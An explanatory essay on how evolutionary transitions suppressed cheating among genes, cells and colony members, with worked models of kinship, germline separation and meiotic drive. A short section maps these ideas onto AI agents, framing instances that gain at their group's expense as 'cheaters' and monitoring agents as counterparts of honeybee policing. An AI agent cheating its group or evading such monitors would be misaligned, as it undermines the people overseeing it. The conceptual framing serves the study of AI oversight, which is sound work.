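# How Major Evolutionary Transitions Suppressed Conflict Among Their Parts, and Which Mechanisms Carry Over to AI Agents

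## The major transitions and the conflicts they had to contain

An animal's body is a group of cells whose distant ancestors lived and reproduced on their own. The body's cells still reproduce by dividing, and the body stays healthy as long as they divide when and where it needs new tissue. In cancer, some cells divide whether or not the body needs new tissue there.

The lining of the bowel is a well-studied example. Stem cells at the bottom of crypts, tiny pits in the bowel wall, keep renewing it. They compete for space there, mostly by chance: one cell drops out, a neighbour's daughter takes its place, and in the end the descendants of a single stem cell fill the crypt, as *Redefining familial adenomatous polyposis* explains. Ordinarily this does no harm, because one normal stem cell renews the lining as well as another. A stem cell that has lost both working copies of the gene *APC* upsets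 the lottery. The APC protein restrains a growth signal on which the stem cells depend. Cells without the protein release substances that block the signal in their neighbours and have no effect on themselves, according to *The CHAMP-study*, the protocol for a trial of lithium against bowel tumours. The normal stem cells then mature and stop renewing the lining, the mutant's descendants take over the crypt, and the result can be an adenoma, a growth that may later turn cancerous. (The takeover is not always so clean. Many adenomas contain more than one lineage of cells, as *Polyclonality overcomes fitness barriers in Apc-driven tumorigenesis* points out.)

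Evolutionary biologists call such a cell a cheater, meaning a variant that gains a larger share within its group while lowering the group's output. The word is a metaphor, and *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) uses it only to mean that a cell breaks a shared rule and gains an advantage over other cells as a result, with no evolved strategy behind it. A human body has trillions of cells, and a great many of them could mutate in this way, yet most bodies keep working for decades. They have several overlapping checks on cell division, and a cell that starts dividing when it shouldn't will often trigger its own death. Among the single-celled ancestors of animals, by contrast, the cells that divided fastest left the most descendants.

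### What counts as a major transition

The evolution of bodies from free-living cells is one of a handful of events that biologists call major evolutionary transitions. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions for such a transition. First, lower-level units (such as genes, cells or insects) that could once reproduce independently must now reproduce only as parts of a larger group (mutual dependence). Second, the group must have so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as an organism in its own right, with traits that serve the reproduction of the whole.

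Some groups meet only one of the two conditions, dependence and little internal conflict, and others meet neither. Social aphids have a soldier caste and little internal conflict, but their queens can still breed without the soldiers, so dependence is missing. *Melipona* bees depend on one another but don't meet the condition on conflict, because a wasteful 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens. Cellular slime moulds, amoebae that live singly and gather into a fruiting body when their environment turns harsh, meet neither condition. Human societies also meet neither, according to West and colleagues' classification.

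Conflict within a group is a matter of degree, and how slight it is can depend on the trait. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, the whole colony acts as a unit when foraging and clearing refuse, but queen and workers are in open conflict over the sex ratio of the young. West and colleagues care about whether the remaining conflict is small enough to ignore, and they consider it mostly a waste of effort to argue over whether a given species has "made" the transition.

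Four transitions matter most here.

Genomes came first. Replicating molecules came together inside compartments, and genes later joined into chromosomes. *Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke, 2014) dates the first cells, and so these first compartments, to about 3.5 billion years ago. A molecule that copied itself faster and contributed nothing could ruin its compartment. Genes on a chromosome replicate together, which is why *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) calls the chromosome a "conflict-mediating institution".

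The eukaryotic cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up animals, plants and fungi, most likely arose when a bacterium began living inside a microbe from another branch, the archaea. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that both had previously lived and reproduced independently. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and cannot reproduce outside it.

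Multicellular bodies arose when daughter cells stayed attached after division. Clarke cites an estimate that this happened independently at least 25 times.

Colonies of ants, termites and some bees and wasps date from around 150 million years ago. Most of their members are workers, which help rear a queen's young and rarely or never breed.

| Transition | Units | Typical conflict | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
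| Genomes | Replicating molecules, later genes | One gene makes extra copies of itself at the others' expense | Chromosomes, on which genes replicate together; in sexual species, an equal chance of entering each egg or sperm |
| Eukaryotic cells | A host cell and the bacteria inside it | One line of resident bacteria multiplies at the expense of the others or of the host | Transmission only along with the host, usually through one parent |
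| Multicellular bodies | Cells | A mutant cell line divides at the body's expense | Founding by a single cell, backed by controls on cell division |
| Insect colonies | Individual insects | Workers lay eggs of their own, or too many larvae develop into queens | Founding by one queen with one mate; in some species, workers destroy other workers' eggs |

Later transitions depended on earlier ones. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that the first multicellular bodies were free of internal conflict because they were small clumps of cloned cells. He adds that this was possible only because earlier transitions had already brought selfish genes and rival organelles under control. A transition can also create a new conflict. Larger bodies required many more cell divisions, each a chance for mutation, so cancer became a problem that small clumps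 had hardly faced.

### Relatives and strangers

The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two kinds. In a fraternal transition, related units join, like the cells of a body or the sisters in an ant colony. In an egalitarian transition, the units are unrelated and often belong to different species, like the host cell and the bacterium that became the mitochondrion.

How conflict is controlled depends on whether the partners are related. A unit can give up reproduction and still have its genes passed on by helping relatives that carry the same ones, as muscle cells and sterile worker ants do. Unrelated partners cannot do this. In a lichen, a partnership of fungus and alga, fungal cells cannot give rise to algal ones, so both partners have to keep reproducing, and cooperation depends on neither outpacing the other. Szathmáry therefore names kinship as the main control in fraternal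 transitions, which join relatives, and fairness in reproduction as the main control in egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners.

Relatedness, written *r*, measures kinship by how much more likely than chance two units are to share inherited variants. It is 1 between clones and 0 between individuals that share no more variants than expected by chance. In a species where both sexes have two sets of chromosomes, it is 0.5 between parent and offspring and between full siblings, and 0.25 between half-siblings.

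Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, uses this measure to state when natural selection favours a costly act of help:

*rB* − *C* > 0

*B* is the benefit to the recipient and *C* the cost to the helper. When benefit and cost are both numbers of young, each has to be weighted by the helper's relatedness to the young in question. Suppose a termite could leave and raise two offspring, or stay and enable its parents to raise three more full siblings than they otherwise would. Then

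(0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 2) = 0.5

The result is positive, so selection favours staying. If the three extra young were only half-siblings, the sum would be (0.25 × 3) − (0.5 × 2) = −0.25, and selection would favour leaving.

Selection can favour helping despite low relatedness if the benefit is large enough. With five extra half-siblings instead of three, the sum is positive again. But the helper is still twice as closely related to its own offspring as to the half-siblings it rears, so a variant that made it help and also lay some eggs of its own could spread. West and colleagues therefore insist that satisfying Hamilton's rule is not enough for a major transition. Conflict over helping disappears when the helper is as closely related to the young it helps to raise as to the young it could have had. That holds in a clone, where both values are 1, and in the family of a strictly monogamous pair,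 where both are 0.5. Selection on the helper then favours whichever course yields the most young.

Bourke points out that a family is still not a clone. Cells in a clone have no conflict of interest over which of them reproduces, but workers in a monogamous colony do if the queen dies and one of them must replace her, because each worker is more closely related to its own potential offspring than to a sister's.

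### Conflict that never breaks out

Potential conflict exists when different members of a group would do best under different outcomes, and it becomes actual when they act on the difference. Potential conflict need not become actual. For example, a colony of ants or bees whose queen has mated with several males contains both full sisters and half-sisters. Each worker would pass on more of its genes if the colony reared its full sisters as the next queens, but workers do not act on this because they cannot effectively tell full sisters from half-sisters.

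Potential conflict can also fail to break out because those who would gain from it lack the power to act. A female larva would usually do better genetically as a queen than as a worker, but Bourke thinks it likely that adults control how larvae develop in many species. Once conflict has broken out, the outcome depends on whether something limits the harm, which he measures by the group's productivity. The best-known example is policing, in which members of a group, or its host, remove the gain from cheating. Honeybee workers police one another by destroying eggs that other workers have laid, so efficiently that a worker gains almost nothing by laying.

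A body has to divide its resources between survival and reproduction. As long as all its cells are genetically identical, the same division is best for all of them. Bourke therefore counts this as a trade-off and leaves it out, although biologists sometimes describe it as a conflict between the soma (the ordinary cells of the body) and the germline (the cell line that can found the next generation).

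### From a parliament of genes to a general theory

In the 1970s, Egbert Leigh made an early version of the argument, applied to genes. Some genetic elements increase their own transmission but harm the organism. This also harms nearly all the other genes, which therefore benefit from any mutation that suppresses the element. Because these genes are far more numerous, such a mutation is likely to arise among them. Leigh called this the "parliament of genes" and showed mathematically how selection could favour a gene that suppresses a distorter of the sex ratio. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, later tested the idea in a much wider set of models and found that the majority generally prevails, partly because selection favours suppression more strongly when an element does more damage.

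In a 1987 book, Leo Buss asked how selection for the properties of a whole body could overwhelm selection among its cells. His answer centred on the separation of germline from soma. A cell line outside the germline leaves no descendants after the body dies, however fast it divides before then.

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry then saw the same problem in genes, cells, bodies and colonies. In their 1995 book, they asked why selection among the parts did not "disrupt integration at the higher level". They also counted as a transition any major change in how organisms store and transmit information, which brought in the genetic code, sex and human language. Szathmáry still defends this broad definition, arguing that new kinds of inheritance and new kinds of individual tend to arrive together. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that the definition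 should cover only the joining of formerly free-living units, because only those events are similar enough for one theory to explain. The narrower definition is better for a question about conflict, since it selects just those events in which former competitors came to reproduce together.

Okasha also passes on a warning from Paul Rainey and colleagues. Researchers on bacteria had got into the habit of calling any substance a microbe secretes a "public good", and any strain that doesn't secrete it a "cheat", without checking whether making the substance burdens the microbe or whether the substance helps other cells. Researchers can make the same mistake with software.

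### Terms for AI agents

Szathmáry has since extended the framework to AI. In April 2026 his institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, announced a paper in which he and his co-authors warn that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, and suggest that evolutionary biology can help contain the risks.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. An instance is one running copy of a model. Each instance has its own working text, which is everything the model can take into account at that moment: its instructions, the messages so far, and the results of any tools it has used. An agent is an instance, with some software around it, that uses tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to carry out a task over many steps. Stored memory is notes or files that outlast the working text and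 that the same agent or another can read later.

Comparing AI agents to cells in a body is awkward because agents act on behalf of somebody, usually a user or a firm. Thousands of instances can run on identical weights, which makes them look perfectly clonal. But one may be buying for one firm while another sells for a rival, and their instructions then give them conflicting goals in a way that doesn't happen between healthy cells in a body.

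A successor is a later model or agent that takes over weights, code, data, instructions or memory from an earlier one. Successors are the closest AI equivalent to offspring, though people largely influence which systems have them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes AI systems that help to design the next generation, while humans decide which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), the counterpart of reproductive success is being selected from candidate models or agents based on evaluations. In both cases, an instance that benefits itself by harming its group affects later generations only if some part of what it did reaches a successor.

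A feature of an AI system that resembles a biological check is therefore a real counterpart only if it removes the same opportunity to gain at the group's expense, and does so by the same mechanism. For example, an AI agent that monitors other agents matches honeybee policing only if its monitoring removes what the others would gain from cheating.

The remaining questions are what suppressed conflict in the major transitions and whether the same mechanisms work among AI agents. Biologists still disagree over how much conflict there was to suppress in those transitions.

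## Models of kinship, single-cell founding and a separate germline

A cheater reproduces faster than the cooperators in its group, but a group full of cheaters produces less than a group full of cooperators. The balance between these effects partly determined how much conflict a transition had to overcome. It depends on how often cheaters and cooperators share a group, and for how long before new groups form. Close kinship and founding by a single cell keep the two types in separate groups. An early germline leaves cheaters less time to multiply among the cells that will found the next generation.

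### Selection within and between groups

The geneticist George Price devised an equation that puts the two effects into separate terms, and Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, applies it to the cells of a body. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in a group, and *w* the average number of offspring that each of its members leaves. *P* and *W* are the same quantities for the whole population. If all groups start at the same size, then

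*W* Δ*P* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* Δ*p*)

Δ stands for the change over one round of reproduction. Cov(*w*, *p*), the covariance between a group's output and its share of cooperators, measures selection between groups. It is positive when groups with more cooperators leave more offspring per member. E(*w* Δ*p*) measures selection within groups. It is the average change in the share of cooperators inside each group, weighted by the group's output.

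Suppose that a cooperator leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring and a cheater leaves 1.5 + 2*p*. The 2*p* is the benefit both get from the cooperators in their group, and the cheater's extra 0.5 comes from not cooperating. The population consists of two groups of 100, and half of all individuals are cooperators. The table gives the cooperators' share before and after one round.

| Make-up of the two groups | First group | Second group | Whole population |
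|---|---|---|---|
| Both evenly mixed | 50% → 44.4% | 50% → 44.4% | 50% → 44.4% |
| 90% and 10% cooperators | 90% → 88.4% | 10% → 7.3% | 50% → 58.7% |
| Each group pure | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 50% → 66.7% |

The cooperators' share falls within every mixed group. In the first group, which has 90 cooperators and 10 cheaters, each cooperator leaves 2.8 offspring and each cheater leaves 3.3. The next generation therefore has 252 cooperators and 33 cheaters, and the cooperators' share falls from 90 to 88.4 per cent. Their share also falls in the second group. But it rises in the population as a whole, because the first group leaves 285 offspring and the second only 165.

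In Price's equation, the between-group term for this case is 0.24 and the within-group term is −0.045, for a total of 0.195. Dividing this by the population's average output, 2.25, gives a rise of 0.087, or 8.7 percentage points. With two evenly mixed groups, the between-group term is zero, so only the within-group loss remains. That loss disappears when both groups are pure.

These numbers follow Hamilton's rule. In the 90/10 case, the average cooperator lives in a group with 82 per cent cooperators (counting itself), and the average cheater in a group with 18 per cent. The difference, 0.64, is the relatedness *r*, which is 0 when groups are evenly mixed and 1 when they are pure. A cooperator gets 2*r* more from its group than a cheater does, but loses 0.5 by cooperating. Its net advantage is therefore 2*r* − 0.5, which is Hamilton's *rB* − *C* with a benefit *B* of 2 and a cost *C* of 0.5.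 Cooperators increase as a share of the whole population whenever *r* is above 0.25.

If the two groups in the 90/10 case keep reproducing and never break up, though, the cheaters' share keeps rising in each. After twelve rounds, the group that started with 90 per cent cooperators has only about 50 per cent. Unless the groups are pure, cooperation lasts only if something keeps recreating the differences between groups.

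The equation's terms also need not match causes. Michod borrows an example from the biologist George Williams. If someone splits a herd of deer at random, some groups will happen to get more of the fast runners and will survive better. The between-group term is then positive, although no deer has helped another. Michod and a colleague, Shelton, therefore look at an individual's "counterfactual fitness", the fitness it would have if it left the group. The groups in the worked example pass this kind of test because an individual's output depends on who else is in its group, but the groups of deer do not pass.

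### How much competition relatedness leaves

Cheating also comes in degrees. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, models competitiveness as a trait *z*, the tendency to take more than one's neighbours. Let *Z* be the average competitiveness in the group. If there is no policing and competing has no other cost, an individual's fitness is

*w* = (*z* / *Z*) × (1 − *Z*)

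The first factor is the individual's share of the group's resources compared with the average share. The second is the total amount of those resources, which shrinks as members compete harder. In overgrazing, for example, the herder with the most animals gets the most grass, but there is less grass for everybody when all the herds are too large.

To find the level at which selection stops changing *z*, suppose that everyone has the same *z* and that a new variant raises it by a tiny amount *e*. Relatives in the group tend to carry the variant as well, so the group's average rises by *re*. The bearer now competes harder than the average member, and its slice grows by the fraction (1 − *r*)*e* / *z*. Meanwhile the pie shrinks by the fraction *re* / (1 − *z*). The gain and the loss cancel when

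(1 − *r*) / *z* = *r* / (1 − *z*)

Multiplying out gives *z* = 1 − *r*. A slightly greedier variant spreads when *z* is below this level, and a slightly more restrained one spreads when *z* is above it. At this level the group's output is 1 − *z* = *r*, where 1 is the output of a group without competition.

Relatedness here again counts an individual as a member of its own group, so ten unrelated individuals have an *r* of 0.1. In Frank's model, they would waste 90 per cent of what they could produce. A large group of full siblings would waste about half, and a clone would waste nothing. The exact figures depend on the assumption that output falls linearly as competition rises. The figure for siblings fits Bourke's point that siblings, unlike members of a clone, can still gain by taking more than their share.

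### What a single founding cell changes

Most bodies grow from one cell, so their cells start as clones with an *r* of 1, but they mutate as they divide. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, point out that the relevant relatedness is at the gene behind the behaviour. A mutation that has just made a cell cheat is absent from every other cell in the body, so the mutant's relatedness to the others at that gene is 0, even if the rest of its DNA is identical to theirs. Kinship therefore does not protect a body against new cheaters that arise during its lifetime.

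Founding each body from a single cell puts cheaters at a disadvantage in the next generation. With the fitnesses from the worked example, in a body where 1 per cent of the cells are cheaters, a cheater leaves 3.48 descendants and a cooperator 2.98, a lead of 17 per cent for the cheater. If new bodies grow from large random samples of these cells, each again has a few cheaters among many cooperators, and the cheaters keep their lead. If each new body grows from one cell, about one in a hundred consists entirely of cheaters and the others have none. The cheaters then leave 1.5 descendants each, half as many as the cooperators' 3, although the cheaters themselves have not changed.

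Grosberg and Strathmann (2007) write in *The Evolution of Multicellularity* that a single-cell stage shifts genetic variation from within bodies to between them. In Price's equation, this moves variation from the within-body term, where selection favors cheaters, to the between-body term, where selection works against them.

Cooperation may not require a single founding cell. If founders were random draws from a large mixed population, *n* of them would have an average relatedness of 1/*n* (each counting itself). The cooperators in the worked example need an *r* above 0.25, so selection would favour them in groups with up to three founders, be neutral at four, and act against them at five or more. But the cells in a bud or a cutting come from one parent and may be close relatives. Grosberg and Strathmann report a model by the geneticist Alexey Kondrashov in which the number of founding cells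 matters much less than how recently they shared an ancestor. A large bud carries hardly more internal variation than a small one if all its cells descend from one recent cell, but the variation can increase dramatically if they are distant relatives.

Plant cells have rigid walls and stay beside their sisters, so the cells of a new shoot usually share a recent ancestor. Many animal cells move about, so a bud could pick up mutant cells from anywhere in the body. Grosberg and Strathmann conclude that animals may need single-cell stages more often than plants. Howe and colleagues note that the number of cell divisions between single-cell stages also matters. Even an occasional single-cell stage would make the group clonal again.

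Single-cell founding may have evolved for reasons other than controlling cheaters. It lets development start afresh instead of building on a complicated adult body, and it means that a useful mutation in the founding cell reaches every cell of the new body. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict played very little part in the origin of any major transition, because the first groups already had a kin structure that left helpers nothing to gain by breeding instead. Bourke agrees about bodies but not insect colonies, and adds that the absence of conflict helps explain how the first bodies could form.

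A bottleneck limits how good cheaters can get at cheating, though it does not stop a cheater such as a cancer from ruining the body in which it arises. Except in the few cancers that can spread from one animal to another, a tumour's adaptations die with its host, and the next tumour has to begin again. Bodies, by contrast, inherit defences that selection has improved over many generations. Howe and colleagues therefore describe cancer cells as "short-sighted" cheats and expect them to break through where the defences are weakest.

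### The case for an early germline

Leo Buss thought founding by a single cell was not enough to prevent conflict among cells, because cheating mutants still arise as a large body grows. If any cell can become an egg or a sperm, a mutant that multiplies faster than its neighbours will contribute more than its share to the next generation. If the germline is set aside early, mutants that arise elsewhere in the body cannot become eggs or sperm.

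Mutants can still arise in the germline, but they have few chances if it separates early and then rarely divides. Fewer divisions mean fewer copying mistakes and less time for a fast-dividing mutant to outgrow the other cells. If a mutant divides 10 per cent more often than ordinary cells, it goes through 11 divisions in the time they go through 10, and has twice as many descendants as an ordinary cell. After 50 ordinary divisions, the mutant has gone through 55 and has 2⁵, or 32, times as many.

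Such a mutant may still be rare. One that appears among the roughly 1,000 cells present after the tenth division starts at about 0.1 per cent of the body and reaches about 1.6 per cent after 40 more rounds. This calculation ignores cell death, although fifty rounds without any would produce far more cells than a human body has. Long germlines are dangerous because new mutants keep appearing, and each has the rest of the time to multiply.

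Michod and Denis Roze built this into a genetic model. One gene determines whether a cell cooperates or defects. Defectors divide 1.1 times as fast as cooperators, and at each division a cooperator has a 0.3 per cent chance of mutating into a defector. The more of a body's cells cooperate, the more offspring it has. A second gene controls the timing of the germline. Its original version lets the cells that will found the next generation divide for 40 units of time, like the rest of the body, and a new version limits them to 5.

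The new version spread, even though the model put it at a disadvantage. Bodies with an early germline passed on fewer defectors, so the gene for an early germline usually occurred alongside the gene for cooperation and spread with it. The cooperative version rose from nearly zero to over 90 per cent of the population. The heritability of fitness, which measures how well a parent body's reproductive success predicts that of its offspring, rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Michod takes this as a sign that the body had become an individual, a unit on which selection could act.

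We can also use the model's settings to separate the two benefits of a short germline, which are fewer mutations and less selection among cells inside the body. Over 40 divisions, mutation alone would turn about 11 per cent of a cooperative cell line into defectors, and the defectors' faster division raises this to about 41 per cent. Over 5 divisions, the corresponding figures are 1.5 and 1.7 per cent. So most of the damage in the long germline comes from selection inside the body, as Buss supposed, and an early germline removes nearly all of it.

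How much this matters in real animals depends on the mutation rate. A 0.3 per cent chance of mutation per division is far higher than biologists find for a typical single gene, although mutations in many genes might make a cell defect. If the rate were a thousand times lower, 40 divisions would turn only about one germ cell in 1,600 into a defector. An early germline could then save at most that fraction of the offspring, and even a small disadvantage of having one would cancel the benefit.

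Frank recounts that Buss and Maynard Smith disagreed on this point. Maynard Smith held that new mutations within one body are so rare that its cells are, for practical purposes, perfectly related. If so, the single-cell stage has already solved the problem. Buss agreed that the mutations had to arise anew in each body but thought they were common enough to matter.

Radzvilavicius, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2016) raise a sharper objection in *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline*. If a selfish mutant gets into an egg, every cell of the offspring carries the mutation, so the mutant has no cooperative cells to exploit. They conclude that competition between cells could produce an early germline only under very restricted conditions, if at all.

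The objection is right that a cheater cannot build on its success from one generation to the next. But the parent still produces some offspring made of defective cells, and in Michod's model this loss is enough for an early germline to spread. This leaves a narrower version of Buss's case, in which an early germline protects a parent from producing bad offspring, and competition among the parent's cells makes that problem worse than mutation alone would.

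Howe and colleagues doubt that the first animals, with so few cells, needed a strict germline. They suggest that some cells first gave up reproduction because doing so made the group more productive, and that selection against conflict may later have moved the separation of the germline to an earlier stage. Michod and Nedelcu (2003) write in *On the Reorganization of Fitness During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* that in the first models, the germline came from a single cell that separated right after the first division. Later versions allowed both the timing and the number of cells to vary.

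### Why the other members might go along

An insect colony concentrates reproduction in a queen, much as a germline concentrates it in a few cells. Reeve and Jeanne (2003), in *From individual control to majority rule*, modeled how a group divides reproduction when nobody is in charge. Every member has the same power, and the combined actions of all the members determine how much each one reproduces. Many theories of how animals divide reproduction assume instead that a dominant individual controls the outcome, but it is hard to see how one queen could control thousands of workers by force.

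The result looks as if one individual were in complete control. Reeve and Jeanne call this individual the "virtual dominant", and it is the member to whom the others are, on average, most closely related. When a queen has mated with many males, each worker's relatedness to her is 0.5, but her relatedness to most of the other workers, who are half-sisters, is only 0.25. Each worker would prefer to be the one who reproduces, but she has little support from the rest, so the queen can monopolise reproduction without any special power.

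Reeve and Jeanne extend the idea to the cells of a body. In a perfect clone, all cells are equally good candidates for the germline, but mutation makes them differ. Cells without new mutations are the best candidates because they match the majority most closely. A cheating mutant, like a half-sister, is a poor candidate because it matches the majority less closely. The argument resembles Leigh's parliament of genes.

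All of this depends on the cells having equal power. A majority can hold back a mutant cell only if the mutant still responds to what its neighbours do, and cancer cells often carry mutations that make them ignore the signals that restrain healthy cells.

### Other explanations for the germline

Biologists have proposed several reasons for a separate germline that do not involve cheating. The simplest is division of labour. Volvocine green algae swim with whip-like flagella, and some species form colonies. Their cells cannot swim for long once they start to divide. Michod and Nedelcu explain that a colony whose cells all divide at once can swim only long enough to produce colonies of 32 cells. Larger colonies need some cells, the soma, to keep swimming while others reproduce. This is a good reason to have a soma even if the cells never compete, but not to set the germline apart early in development,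 since the cells could take up their roles much later.

An older explanation, which goes back to the nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann, is that a separate germline protects eggs and sperm from mutation. This explanation fits eggs much better than sperm. Radzvilavicius and colleagues note that human sperm are the product of about 30 cell divisions at puberty and 400 by the age of 30, in a tissue with a high metabolic rate. So many divisions are also a problem for Buss's explanation, because they give mutants a long time to compete. Howe and colleagues describe mutations that make sperm-producing stem cells multiply faster. Older fathers are therefore more likely to pass on these mutations, which cause developmental disorders in their children. In males, then, a separate germline keeps out mutants from the rest of the body but allows a good deal of competition among its own cells.

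The "dirty work" hypothesis holds that some of the body's necessary jobs damage DNA, and that if somatic cells do those jobs, the damage dies with them. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos discuss this hypothesis in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, along with a broader version in which the body can expose most of its cells to mutation because only a few have descendants in the next generation. They cite a finding that, in one large group of fungi, the lineages that form spores have lower mutation rates than the surrounding tissue.

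That finding supports the hypothesis, but several rival hypotheses predict the same result. Whatever the original reason for a germline, selection will favour more accurate copying in cells whose mistakes reach the offspring. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos suggest a way to tell the explanations apart. Some biologists think that competition among eggs, sperm and their precursors removes many harmful mutations before a new body forms. If this is the main way harmful mutations are removed, a lower mutation rate in the germline should bring little extra benefit. If the soma is mainly a buffer against damage, copying should be much more accurate in the germline than elsewhere.

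Radzvilavicius and colleagues give the most detailed alternative, which concerns mitochondria. These have their own DNA, which an animal usually inherits only from its mother. A cell contains many copies of this DNA, some of them faulty. When the cell divides, the copies double in number and go to the two daughter cells at random, so one daughter may get more faulty copies than the other. After many divisions, some cells have many mutations and others have almost none. That variety is useful in eggs because selection can then favour offspring from the eggs with the fewest mutations. But every division also adds copying errors.

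Whether an early germline pays depends on which of these effects is stronger. The model compares egg cells that separate after 3 divisions with egg cells that separate after 10. A cell's fitness is

1 − (*m* / *M*)²

where *m* of its *M* mitochondria are faulty. A cell with half its mitochondria faulty therefore loses only a quarter of its fitness, which reflects the fact that people with mitochondrial diseases often have no symptoms until most of the copies are faulty. When copying errors were common, the gene for an early germline tended to spread. It tended to disappear when copying errors were rare compared with damage that builds up whether or not a cell divides, for example from ultraviolet light.

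In the model, a more complex body, with eight tissues instead of one, was less likely to evolve an early germline. The model treats a body as only as good as its worst tissue, so a body with many tissues suffers more from faulty mitochondria and gains more from the variety that late-forming eggs provide. Large eggs with many mitochondria also made an early germline less likely, because they reduce the random differences between cells in the first few divisions. Extra divisions within the germline restored those differences.

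Radzvilavicius and colleagues use this last result to explain why a human female produces more than six million egg precursors before birth when all but about 500,000 die, seemingly at random, by the start of puberty. In their account, the surplus is a by-product of the extra divisions, which make the surviving eggs more varied.

The model uses mutation rates much higher than natural ones to keep the computation manageable, although a version with 60 divisions instead of 10 gave the same pattern at rates about a hundred times lower. It also leaves out selection among the mitochondria inside a cell. *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy dictates mammalian germline* (Colnaghi, Pomiankowski and Lane, 2021), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, added this selection and used realistic mutation rates for mice and humans. It found that selection among mitochondria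 is important, as when a developing egg gathers selected ones into a cluster called the Balbiani body. Since fathers rarely pass on mitochondria, neither model explains why males have a separate germline.

Buss's theory and the mitochondrial theory can both explain why plants have no early germline. Buss pointed to their rigid cell walls, which keep mutant cells from spreading through the plant, and Radzvilavicius and colleagues point to the low mutation rate of plant mitochondria. The theories differ more clearly over animals such as sponges and corals, whose cells move freely but whose mitochondria rarely mutate. If competition between cells were the main reason for an early germline, these animals should benefit from one. They have no early germline, as the mitochondrial theory predicts.

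## Models of equal transmission and policing

Kinship reduces conflict because a unit's neighbours carry many of the same genes. Conflict can also be low among unrelated units if none can out-reproduce the others within the group. As Frank restates Egbert Leigh's argument, a unit that cannot out-reproduce its neighbours can leave more copies of itself only by raising the output of the whole group.

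Suppose an animal carries two versions of a gene and leaves four offspring. If each version is equally likely to enter each egg or sperm, each reaches two offspring on average. A mutation that helps the animal raise a fifth offspring increases its average to 2.5. But a mutation that got into 95 per cent of the eggs or sperm and reduced the number of offspring to three would reach 2.85 on average, so it would spread even though it left the animal worse off. Equal transmission prevents mutations from spreading this way.

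Under equal transmission, chance alone determines which offspring receive a gene. Frank compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing what their place in it will be.

### How meiosis gives both chromosomes an equal chance

Most cells of an animal carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, while an egg or sperm carries only one set. Meiosis, the process that halves the number, has four main steps:

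1. The cell copies every chromosome, and the two copies stay attached.
2. Matching chromosomes from the two parents pair up and swap stretches of DNA (recombination).
3. The cell divides, and the members of each pair go to opposite daughter cells. Chance determines which goes where, separately for each pair.
4. Both daughter cells divide, and the attached copies come apart. The result is four cells with one set of chromosomes each.

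If the parent has two versions of a gene, two of the four cells produced by meiosis carry one version and two carry the other. Gregor Mendel worked out the resulting pattern of inheritance long before anyone showed that chromosomes carry genes (Zanders, 2022, *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?*).

The opportunities to cheat differ between the sexes. In females, only one of the four cells becomes an egg, so a variant gains if it gets into that cell more than half the time. In males, all four cells normally become sperm, so a variant can't gain that way, but it can gain by disabling the sperm that lack it. *Testing a candidate meiotic drive locus identified by pool sequencing* reserves the name "true" meiotic drive for the female kind, but many biologists use "meiotic drive" for both.

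A sperm killer must not destroy the sperm that carry it. One common solution combines a poison that spreads to neighbouring cells with an antidote that stays in the cell that makes it. If the poison and the antidote come from separate genes, recombination can split them up, and a chromosome with only the poison gene kills its own sperm. Such drivers therefore depend on the two genes lying so close together that recombination rarely separates them.

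### When a driver can spread

Let *k* be the fraction of a carrier's eggs or sperm that contain the driver. Without drive, *k* is 0.5. Let *s* be the fraction of its offspring that a carrier loses because of the driver. While the driver is rare, nearly all carriers have a single copy and mate with non-carriers. If drive acts in both sexes, the driver spreads when

2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1

With *k* = 0.95, the driver is transmitted 1.9 times as often as an ordinary gene. It can therefore spread even if it reduces its carriers' number of offspring by up to 47 per cent (1 − 1/1.9).

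Drive often acts in only one sex. The factor 2*k* then becomes *k* + 0.5, because carriers of the other sex pass the driver to half their offspring. With *k* = 0.95, this factor is 1.45, and the largest fitness loss at which the driver can spread drops to 31 per cent, which is still large.

Part of the harm a sperm killer does to its carrier comes from the killing itself. To reach *k* = 0.95, a killer has to destroy about 95 per cent of the sperm that lack it, which leaves the male with 53 per cent of his sperm. If his fertility fell in proportion, he would lose 47 per cent of his offspring, and sperm carrying the killer would fertilise no more eggs than they would have without the killing. A sperm killer gains when males produce more sperm than they need, because the surviving sperm then fertilise eggs that the dead sperm would otherwise have fertilised.

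The rule refers to the harm a single copy does. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* found that a driver could always invade if it harmed only plants with two copies, because a rare driver hardly ever occurs twice in the same plant. As the driver spread, plants with two copies became common, and in about 98 per cent of cases the driver settled at an intermediate frequency instead of taking over. If a single copy did the full harm, the driver could rarely invade.

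### The parliament of genes

In Leigh's parliament of genes, most genes share the harm from a driver but not its benefit. Suppose a mutation on another chromosome restores fair meiosis. Fewer of the offspring that inherit the mutation will then also inherit the driver, so the mutation's carriers are healthier on average, and it spreads. In *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact* (1991), the geneticist James Crow reports a mathematical result that genes restoring fair meiosis always increase in frequency if they are unlinked to the driver, meaning inherited independently of it.

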